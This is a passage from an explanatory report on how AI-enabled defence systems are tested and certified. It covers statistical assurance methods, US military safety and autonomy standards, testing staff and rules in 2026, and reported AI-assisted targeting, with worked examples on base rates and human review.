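The US defence equivalent is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which runs the autonomous software in a virtual environment and looks for regions where performance is poor or where small changes in the input make a large difference (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*). Testers try those cases first on the physical system, then use the results to improve the simulation.

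A failure found this way is a counterexample, at least in the simulator, and testers can try to reproduce it on the real system. Finding no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the search may have missed them. Finding 12 failures in 10,000 runs also doesn't mean that the system fails 0.12% of the time, because the program was designed to look for failures. Somebody still has to judge how much each failure matters. For example, Haugh and colleagues describe a weakness that users can accept because it appears only in heavy rain below −40 °C.

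### Rare-event simulation

Rare-event simulation also makes failures more common, but it records by how much, so engineers can calculate the true rate. Suppose a drone crashes only if a strong gust coincides with a sensor dropout. Gusts occur in one flight in 10,000 and dropouts in one in 1,000. If they are independent, the drone crashes once in 10 million flights, and ordinary simulation would need about 30 million flights to rule out a higher rate.

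In one example, an aircraft crashes only when two independent events, with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001, occur in the same flight. In importance sampling, engineers make each event happen in half of the simulated flights, so about 2,500 of 10,000 runs end in a crash. They weight each crash by (0.0001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5), or 4 in 10 million, to correct for the exaggerated probabilities. Adding up these weights and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct answer of one in 10 million. Another method, splitting, breaks a rare failure into stages. If one flight in ten reaches each of six stages from the one before, the probability of failure is one in a million, and each stage needs only a modest number of runs.

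The result estimates the failure rate only in the simulator, with a margin of error. If storms cause both gusts and dropouts, so that one gust in 100 coincides with a dropout, the true rate is ten times higher. The margin of error does not account for this, or for kinds of failure that the simulator cannot produce.

### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which expresses how likely engineers consider each possible failure rate before the test. They give the figure that people often mistake a confidence level for, the probability that the system meets its target. Littlewood and Strigini derive a formula for a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing:

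> probability of no failure in the next *t* hours = ((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))<sup>*a*</sup>.

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the prior. With no prior knowledge, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so after 1,000 hours without failure there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without failure.

If *a* stays at 1, *b* acts as extra failure-free hours that nobody has observed. Suppose engineers want to claim a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. *b* must then be 999,000 hours, so almost all the support for the claim comes from what they believed before testing.

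A good record with earlier products justifies only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* past projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes in eight projects therefore give a 90% chance. Even this estimate assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when it uses a new kind of network.

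Proofs can also support a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that careful development and proof are mainly evidence that software may have no faults at all. This argument suits a small, verified program, but not a perception network known to get some images wrong. The Bayesian guarantee is a probability, and it doesn't hold if the prior was too optimistic or the conditions change.

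### Conformal prediction

NNV and n2v, two of the verifiers in the 2026 competition, now offer conformal prediction as a probabilistic alternative to proof. In a simple version, the tool draws 999 inputs at random from the set *X*, runs the network on each, and records each output's distance from a reference value. It uses the largest distance as its bound. If the tool drew one more input in the same way, each of the 1,000 inputs would be equally likely to have the largest distance, so the new input's distance would exceed the bound with a probability of at most one in 1,000.

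This argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks far too large for a proof. However, the probability is an average over all the samples the tool might have drawn. With a sample of 999 inputs, there can be a 37% chance that more than one input in 1,000 exceeds the bound. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 inputs, by the same 3/*p* rule. Statisticians call a guarantee that limits this chance "probably approximately correct", and Samari and colleagues list it among the main ways to draw formal conclusions from limited data.

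An output can fall within a bound and still be wrong. With labelled examples, the same method can produce a set of answers, such as "truck or ship", that contains the correct one with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee is closer to functional correctness, but it is also an average. If 2% of the images show ambulances, the sets could omit the correct answer for every ambulance and the method could still reach 95%.

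The guarantee holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. If a tool samples random pixel changes around a photograph, its result applies only to random changes. A proof of local robustness must also rule out the one change in a billion that would make the network fail.

### What changes when an enemy chooses the conditions

A failure rate is an average over the conditions in which a system is used, weighted by how often each occurs. An enemy can change how often they occur. Suppose a drone's detector recognises every vehicle except those with one unusual camouflage pattern, which one vehicle in 100,000 carries. A test on 3,000 vehicles chosen at random has a 97% chance of finding no fault, and the testers may correctly claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every vehicle, the detector fails every time. More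 random tests of the same kind would have given a more precise failure rate for the original mix of vehicles, which the detector no longer faces.

An enemy can also create conditions that would rarely arise by chance. Haugh and colleagues mention illusions of nearby objects that repeatedly trigger a drone's collision avoidance. They suggest countering such attacks by treating the environment as a "thinking adversary" that learns to defeat the system in simulation while the system learns to cope. This can expose weaknesses before an enemy finds them, but the enemy can keep looking for others after the simulations end.

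Worst-case guarantees hold no matter who picks the input. A formal proof is one example, but it holds only for the set of inputs it covers, and an attacker with paint can change pixels by far more than 1/255. Samari and colleagues describe another kind, which relies on a known limit to how fast a system's output can change. If a car's braking force changes by at most 2 units per metre of distance, and testers try distances 0.1 metres apart, every untested distance lies within 0.05 metres of a tested one, so the braking forces at the two distances differ by at most 0.1 units. However, the number of tests multiplies with every added variable, as the number of cells does in reachability analysis, so the method is impractical for camera images.

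Armed forces also have few representative trials. Waymo can collect millions of miles of data a week on the streets where its cars work, but armed forces can't collect data from a future war in peacetime. A live trial may use up a missile and a target, and 20 firings without a failure only rule out failure rates above 14%. Trials can also share a flaw with the training data. Haugh and colleagues mention image systems that had learned to tell US from Russian military equipment by how bright the picture was. If the test pictures came from the same collections, such a system could pass without error.

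For some tasks, a few dozen trials are enough. If a navy can accept one missed mine in 20, it needs 59 detections in a row to show with 95% confidence that its vehicle meets that standard. The result applies to a real minefield only if the enemy's mines are similar to those in the trials and hidden in similar ways.

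## How certain must a defence system be, and how does that depend on the task?

The figure of 59 detections follows from the navy's willingness to accept one missed mine in 20. That acceptable miss rate depends on the consequences of missing a mine and on how the navy would otherwise look for mines, so it cannot be derived from statistics alone.

In the 2019 slides, Redfield compared what research, industry and defence demand of an autonomous system:

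| | Academic research | Industry | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating time | About 2 hours | Days to months | Hours to months |
| Variability of surroundings | Moderate | Low | High |
| Modifications | Frequent | None | Intermittent |
| Acceptable failures | Frequent | Few | Very few |
| Consequences of a mistake | Negligible | Expensive | Catastrophic |
| Tolerance for risk | High | Moderate | Low |

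Defence systems operate in the most varied surroundings, and their mistakes have the worst consequences. Military software also changes, and each change may require new evidence, whereas a factory robot can run for months partly because nobody changes the robot or the factory. Redfield added that defence has smaller economies of scale, because the cost of verifying each system is spread over fewer copies.

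The columns are only a rough division, since driverless cars fall under industry but meet varied surroundings, get frequent updates and can kill people. A single column for defence also hides Redfield's own point that some defence tasks need more certainty than others. The slides do not identify those tasks, but the obvious first thing to consider is how much harm an error could do.

Haugh and colleagues, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote in 2018 that the most striking successes of AI had come where errors did little harm. Military errors, such as designating the wrong target or responding to a cyberattack that never happened, can be very harmful. Apart from work on driverless cars, they knew of few research programmes on tasks with "highly asymmetric hazard functions", where some errors do far more damage than others. Driverless cars have since built up a good safety record, but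 using more real-world data than any armed force can collect in peacetime.

### An alarm that is right 9% of the time

Suppose a detector searches aerial images for enemy vehicles. It catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and one object in 1,000 is a target. Among 100,000 objects there are

- 100 targets, of which the detector flags 95, and
- 99,900 other objects, of which it flags 999.

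That makes 1,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 9%, are right. In general,

> share of alarms that are right = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of objects that are targets.

This detector would greatly help an analyst searching a queue of images. It cuts the number of objects the analyst has to look at to find one target from about 1,000 to 12, although it misses five of the 100 targets. But a weapon that fired at every alarm would hit more than ten wrong objects for each target.

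The overall error rate does not show any of this. Bensalem and colleagues define it so that every error counts equally, which gives the detector an error rate of about 1%. A detector that never flags anything is useless, but its error rate is only 0.1% because it misses only the 100 targets and raises no false alarms.

Even if the detector caught every target, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. To make 90% of alarms correct, developers would have to cut false alarms from one object in 100 to about one in 9,500. Moving the detector to a place where one object in ten is a target would make 91% of alarms correct without any change to the network. How trustworthy an alarm is therefore depends on how common targets are where the detector is used.

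How trustworthy it needs to be depends on the two kinds of error. Let *H* be the harm of acting on a false alarm and *M* the harm of ignoring a real target. If an alarm is right with probability *p*, acting on it does less harm on average than ignoring it when

> (1 − *p*)*H* < *pM*, or *p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*).

If checking a false alarm takes an analyst one minute, and missing a target is as bad as wasting 1,000 minutes, then any alarm with more than a 0.1% chance of being right is worth checking. Firing on an alarm with a 9% chance of being right would make sense only if hitting the wrong object were less than a tenth as bad as letting a target go, and no army could defend that judgement when the wrong object may be a bus.

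### How the US military turns consequences into required evidence

In practice, people rarely agree on numbers for *H* and *M*, so safety standards use broad categories. The main US military standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers start with a hazard and rate the mishap it could cause. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Meeting any one criterion in a row is enough:

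| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

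The standard also has a criterion for environmental damage at each level.

Engineers then combine severity with probability. In the standard's example scale, "occasional" means a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 100, "remote" means between one in a million and one in 1,000, and "improbable" means anything lower. A catastrophic mishap is a high risk if it is occasional or more likely, a serious risk if remote, and a medium risk if improbable. Engineers can reduce the risk below medium only by eliminating the hazard.

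These probabilities mean little without a unit, and the standard allows several, including flight hours, missile firings and the life of one item. For a drone that flies 1,000 hours in its life, one mishap per million lifetimes is one per billion flight hours, which is a thousand times rarer than one per million flight hours.

For software, the Department of Defense does not rely on probability, because a program is usually specific to its application and has no failure history from which to estimate a rate. Engineers instead rate how much control the software has:

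1. **Autonomous.** The software controls hardware, and nothing else can reliably step in to prevent a mishap.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. This category also includes displays that require an operator to act immediately.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** A person or another system must complete the software's command, or the software informs critical decisions. In either case, redundant and independent safeguards cover every hazard.
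4. **Influential.** Operators use the software's information, but do not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. **No safety impact.**

Severity and control together give a criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

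The index sets the level of rigour, which is the amount and kind of development and test evidence that developers must produce. For index 1, they must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 doesn't require the code analysis, and index 3 doesn't require the design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

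A programme can still go ahead without this evidence if someone with the authority to do so accepts the risk. If the developers skip the tasks for index 1, the programme manager must either pay for them or prepare a formal risk assessment for accepting a high risk. At index 2 the risk to accept is serious, at index 3 medium and at index 4 low. A separate Pentagon instruction sets out who may accept each level of risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

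The tables in MIL-STD-882E date from 2012. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 amendment that added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it, but lists no change to the tables. By October 2024, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, expected a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the group recommended one. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reported that the planned additions included guidance on AI. Mutuel, who works in an Army aviation safety office, thought current safety requirements were probably not suited to AI, and said the office was adapting its own criteria for severity, control and rigour. The US Air Force's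 safety rules still cited the amended 882E in May 2026 (US Air Force, 2026).

### Civil aviation's assurance levels

Civil aviation uses a similar ladder. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, the worst effect of a failure determines a program's design assurance level. The level in turn determines how many objectives the developers must meet, as Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* sets out:

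| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The corresponding limits on the failure rate are one in a billion for level A, one in 10 million for level B and one in 100,000 for level C. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, gives the same one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures in Europe, as an average per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this limit to an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may account for only a hundredth of that rate, or one accident per billion flight hours.

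The number of objectives falls most sharply between levels C and D. Level D also drops code coverage measurements, which reveal little about a neural network. It therefore makes sense to introduce machine learning in functions where little depends on it. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) gives similar advice without naming a level. It recommends that early learned components be trained on large, high-quality datasets, stay fixed once in service, and work within a defined operational design domain. It also recommends designing the rest of the aircraft so that less depends on these components.

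Starting at a low assurance level gives engineers practice but does little to justify a later move to a higher one. Ten thousand hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about three per 10,000 hours, and the limit for level A is far lower.

### Four tasks

Applying the US tables to four typical tasks shows how much the required certainty depends on the details of use. A real programme would begin with its own hazard analysis.

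| Task | Worst mishap | Severity | Control | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance on a large drone | Collision with a crewed aircraft | Catastrophic | 1 | 1 |
| Identifying a target, with automatic weapon release | Strike on civilians or friendly troops | Catastrophic | 1 | 1 |
| Navigating an expendable reconnaissance drone over empty land | Loss of the drone | Negligible | 1 | 4 |
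| Predicting spare-part needs | None | None | 5 | 5 |

The collision-avoidance software steers the drone itself, and a remote pilot may have no time to correct a wrong turn. If the pilot steered instead and the software only displayed an instruction to turn, which the pilot had to obey at once, the software would move to category 2, but the index would still be 1. The index would change to 2 only if redundant, independent safeguards also protected against a collision, such as separate systems that use different sensors.

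If an officer has to approve every strike, target identification software might qualify for category 3 and index 2. But the officer's approval is not an independent safeguard if it is based on the same image the detector misclassified. Without other safeguards, the index stays at 1. The definition of a mishap also leaves out missed targets. A detector that never recognises an enemy vehicle causes no unintentional strikes, so this analysis would show little wrong with it, although troops who rely on it may die.

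Suppose an expendable drone costs $50,000 and weighs a few kilograms. Over empty land, its software needs only safety-specific testing, even though the software has full control. Over a town, a falling drone could kill someone, which makes the mishap catastrophic and raises the index to 1. In the criticality table, a tiny chance of death counts as much as a large one. Programmes may apply for approval of a different table, but the standard's guidance is that it should be at least as strict. The Military Aviation Authority scales its scrutiny of uncertified drones to the assessed risk to life and the intended use, which suits cheap drones better.

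A bad forecast of demand for spare parts leaves aircraft waiting for repairs or fills warehouses with parts that nobody needs. Neither outcome is a mishap, as long as mechanics never let an aircraft fly with a worn part because they have no replacement. Under that condition, the standard requires no safety evidence, even for a program that always predicts zero demand.

Other procedures do examine performance. The Army process that Mutuel describes has a safety certification and a separate suitability certification, which verifies that equipment meets its performance requirements. For the spare-parts program, nearly all the relevant evidence concerns suitability. An army could accept a forecaster that is right 80% of the time if its current method is right 70% of the time, since it can test both against past orders and a mistake wastes only money and time.

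### Does more rigour mean more correct behaviour?

A level of rigour mostly measures what the developers did. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says DO-178C sets out objectives for the development process, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Meeting all 71 objectives does not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, and no practical test could confirm that rate either.

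A careful development process is still good evidence for conventional software, because most faults, like those in seL4, come from human mistakes that reviews and analysis can find. A network's faults come mainly from its data and training. Index 1 requires code analysis and index 2 does not, but code analysis reveals little about a network's weights, so the additional check on the most dangerous learned components is poorly suited to finding their faults.

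The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warned programme offices that the usual testing and analysis may not be enough for learned functions in safety-critical roles, which may need special architectures and tailored standards. The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test for correct function in all foreseeable conditions.

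Safety analysts can avoid the problem by setting the probability of software failure to 1 when they calculate the risk of a mishap, which slides from a conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe as common practice. The rest of the system must then prevent the mishap without relying on the software. This is sensible for collision avoidance if there is a second system. It doesn't help with target identification, because a detector that always fails has no military value, however safe the rest of the weapon is.

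In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) proposed combining evidence about the process with evidence about the product, such as proofs and test results. Developers would state each claim explicitly, for example that a drone will not crash into obstacles, and explain how the evidence supports it. Claims can also concern the task, so this approach can cover function as well as safety. It also makes gaps in the evidence easier to see, such as when a completed code review is used to support the claim that a network recognises tanks.

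### When a tool moves to a new use

The classification holds only for the use the engineers intended. Suppose mechanics notice that the spare-parts program predicts wear well, and begin to leave rotor bearings in place until it predicts a failure. A wrong forecast can now bring down a helicopter. If the mechanics have no other check on the bearings, the index goes from 5 to 1, even though the code is the same. The image detector's classification can change in the same way if busy analysts start forwarding its alarms to an artillery unit without looking at them.

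MIL-STD-882E requires programme offices to watch for changes in users and missions after a system enters service, and to reassess the risk. But a tool with index 5 has needed no safety analysis, so the safety office may have little reason to monitor it.

One remedy is to approve specific uses of a system instead of the system as a whole. Tate and colleagues compare this to a driving licence, which covers certain vehicles and purposes. Their example is a reconnaissance drone that has trouble avoiding obstacles in high winds. It might first get a licence for light winds over flat terrain, then for either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, and finally for general operations.

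*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes certifying a system for specific uses in specific contexts, and revising the permitted combinations as evidence comes in. Testing would start in the laboratory, move to real surroundings under close control, and end with monitored use in the permitted combinations. The paper describes a delivery drone that has to land wherever it loses its wireless connection, possibly on top of a delivery robot. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so approval for the suburbs should not extend to the city centre.

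The base-rate example supports this approach, because the same detector's alarms can be correct 9% or 91% of the time, depending on where it flies. Somebody still has to enforce the limits. A commander under attack may have good reasons to use a drone in conditions that its licence excludes, where the evidence behind the licence does not show how the drone will perform.

### Can the human reviewer catch the error?

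Human review can greatly improve a weak detector's results. Suppose an officer examines all 1,094 alarms and approves 95% of the real targets but only 1% of the false alarms. The officer then approves about 90 targets and 10 other objects, so about 90% of the approvals are right.

This calculation assumes that the officer finds the false alarms no harder to judge than other objects, but they are likely to be the objects that look most like targets. If the officer approves half of them, about 500 wrong objects are approved and only 15% of the approvals are right. A second sensor or a report from the ground would help more than another look at the same picture.

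Reviewing the alarms at 30 seconds each also takes the officer nine hours. An officer who sees only alarms cannot find the five targets that the detector missed.

Mutuel's slides distinguish AI that assists a human decision, AI that cooperates with people, and AI that decides for itself, with or without a possible override. The Army office expected to handle all of these except systems that nobody can override. An override lowers the certainty required of the software only if the operator can recognise an error before it causes damage.

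### The cost of waiting

Demanding too much certainty can also lead to deaths. Suppose a navy's crews miss one mine in 10, a new underwater vehicle misses one in 15, and the navy accepts no more than one in 20. If it rejects the vehicle, its crews will have to keep working near the mines and will miss 30 of every 300 instead of 20.

The Military Aviation Authority suggests that it may be appropriate to show that an AI system performs at least as well as the existing method it replaces. In this example, the navy would need evidence that the vehicle misses fewer than one mine in 10. Twenty-nine detections in a row would be enough for 95% confidence, but a vehicle that misses one mine in 15 would achieve such a run only about one time in seven. A fair trial would have to be longer and allow some misses.

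Even if the vehicle and the crews miss the same number of mines on average, the vehicle's misses may all be of one type, while the crews' are scattered. An enemy could exploit that weakness, as with the camouflage pattern described earlier. Commanders who trust the vehicle may also send ships through waters they would otherwise have avoided. Averages are a safer guide for spare parts because an enemy doesn't choose which parts wear out.

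## What do defence ministries require in 2026, and what do they get?

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires verification and testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human input.

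This requirement covers function as well as safety. The definition of failure includes an inability to perform as intended. According to a note, minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so a weapon that never fires would not comply.

The directive does not quantify "sufficient confidence". The previous version, from 2012, called for testing to "ensure" these results, and Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will work. But without a figure, two officials can disagree about whether a weapon passed the same test. The standard depends on the possible consequences of hitting an unintended target. The directive sets no minimum thresholds for reliability, but it directs the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee setting them.

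The same under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI elements, the matching duty covers only requirements for putting the Pentagon's ethical principles into practice. Reliability is one of those principles, so they do cover function. Still, each programme office has to answer Redfield's question about what the right thing is by working out for itself what its network should output, and then show that the AI is robust according to those design requirements.

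### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The armed service or agency that develops the weapon has to test it. Three senior officials also review it twice. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering check, among other things, that the programme has a plan for establishing reliability and effectiveness. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the reviewers check that tests have assessed the weapon's performance under realistic conditions and that programmers can change the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

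Many systems do not need this review. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, or to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and drones, though both kinds must still be tested. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it excludes an underwater vehicle that only searches for mines, even if many ships depend on the result.

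The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested, but without the senior officials checking whether the testing was good enough. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any such waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

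The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Two weeks after the early September deadline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version as the policy on human judgement.

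### What the testers have to measure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more detailed rules for operational testing, which means testing a finished system under realistic conditions. Testers must keep a dataset that the developers never see. It must represent the conditions of use, share no examples with the training data, and include some examples of a kind absent from that data. This should help expose systems like those that Haugh and colleagues mention, which had learned to judge equipment by the brightness of the picture.

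Programmes must also plan to report metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. The vehicle detector in the earlier example has an accuracy of 99%, a recall of 95% and a precision of 9%. A developer free to choose which figures to publish could leave out the precision. The manual sets no pass mark, because each programme defines the performance it needs.

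Testers must evaluate the network both on its own and inside the complete system, with its operators. They must measure how often the system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it does something unintended. These two rates come close to a statistical measure of functional correctness. For programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list, the director of operational test and evaluation can approve exceptions.

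The manual's biggest gap is that it excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and reinforcement learning until procedures for testing them mature. Many AI pilots are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a wider set of methods for testing during development, including adversarial testing and runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches to a verified backup when needed. It also supports certifying systems for particular tasks, much like the driving licence Tate and colleagues proposed.

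The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to AI across British defence. It requires assurance throughout a system's life and requires each defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI.

None of these documents requires formal proof for approval. Requiring proof of correct function would exclude nearly every weapon that recognises targets in images, because nobody can write down the property to prove. The US rules do allow a programme to offer a proof as part of its verification, for example a proof about the software that limits where a weapon may fire.

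### Thirty days to deploy a new model

The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026, however, created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by law, and required the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Directives and manuals are policy, not law, so in principle the board could waive much of the testing they require, except where they repeat a duty that Congress has imposed.

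Thirty days is enough time to learn something useful. By the 3/*p* rule, ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without a mistake. The model can produce them in an afternoon, but if an analyst needs half an hour to check each one, checking them all takes 1,500 hours, or about a month of full-time work for nine analysts.

But this covers one task under one set of conditions, and a general-purpose model may do dozens of tasks. Summarising intercepted messages and proposing targets need separate tests with separate experts. A month is also too short to learn how officers behave once they are used to the model being right.

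Kane and Chaudhry support much of the strategy and think many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner. But they say the department has not built up its ability to evaluate models at the same pace. The department set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, missed it, and by mid-August had said nothing about their status. Assurance is one of the four pillars of NSPM-11, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, the document does not specify which office is responsible for it or provide money for the work.

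### How many people check the evidence

The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) takes this figure from an October 14 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, nearly four years after the plan began. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way.

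These vacancies suggest that shared methods will arrive late. They don't show that any weapon went untested, because the armed services do most of the testing themselves.

The independent testers have also lost staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the director of operational test and evaluation by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, saying a review had found redundant and non-essential work. The office approves exceptions to the testing manual and judges whether major weapons have met the standard of "sufficient confidence". A smaller office can still do that for a few programmes, but the Pentagon now wants many more autonomous systems and wants to change them often.

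### AI-assisted targeting in Operation Epic Fury

The largest public example of AI use is in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

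These numbers measure speed, but not how many proposed targets the system identified correctly, how many an officer rejected, or how many real targets the system missed. The totals are equally consistent with 1% of 13,000 strikes hitting the wrong object, which would be 130 strikes, and with 0.1%, which would be 13.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If an officer spent half an hour on each, a day's list would take 500 hours, or a 12-hour shift for 42 officers. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a later peak of 5,000 targets in a day, which would need more than 200 officers. Armies can find that many, but each officer also needs a source of information other than the system's recommendation. Oliverio quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September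 that people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

Directive 3000.09 barely restricts this kind of software. Software that counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review because an officer still selects the targets, and the directive does not apply to software that does not count as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would help, because a wrong recommendation that an officer approves does as much damage as a wrong decision by the weapon. It would also put much ordinary planning software under review unless the Pentagon defined the category carefully.

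Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither position, whatever its merits, is evidence of how well a model works, because a model can be bad at a lawful use. Once suppliers no longer restrict what their models may do, the Pentagon's own tests have to establish which tasks each model can handle, and its operational testing manual does not yet cover generative AI.

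### Which part failed?

A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, drew attention to AI targeting in March 2026. The strike alone does not show that AI was at fault, since at least four different faults can put a school on a target list:

- A network mistakes the building for a barracks in a satellite image. This is a fault of learned function.
- A program swaps two digits when it converts the coordinates. This is an ordinary software fault, of the kind that formal verification can rule out.
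- A database still lists the building as a barracks years after it became a school. The software may then work exactly as specified.
- An officer approves the target without looking at a recent image.

The faults can also combine, for example when an officer trusts an old database entry because a language model's summary states it without qualification. To tell the faults apart, investigators need the model's inputs and outputs, the database entry and a record of what the officer saw, none of which are included in strike totals.

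Public measurements of target recognition are rare, and the best-known ones predate the current systems. Manson (2024), in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Tucker (2021), in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, described an experimental program trained to spot a missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%.

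Both are clearly faults of learned function, because the conditions of use differed from the training data. They are weak evidence of how well Maven works in 2026, but they show why an operator should not rely on a network's own confidence score and why the testing manual is right to require examples unlike those in training.

Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which advanced language models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. This is weaker evidence for targeting because the benchmark dates from 2025, models have improved a lot since then, and an officer who asks about a target can give the model documents, while a general knowledge quiz is answered without them.

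Trials of uncrewed boats have exposed more ordinary problems. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one boat stalled and another ran into it. A few weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. Nothing in the report suggests that a neural network misread a scene. Conventional verification of the interface between the two programs might have prevented some of the trouble, so some problems that look like immature AI come from not applying methods engineers have had for decades.

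### Is slow testing a danger in itself?

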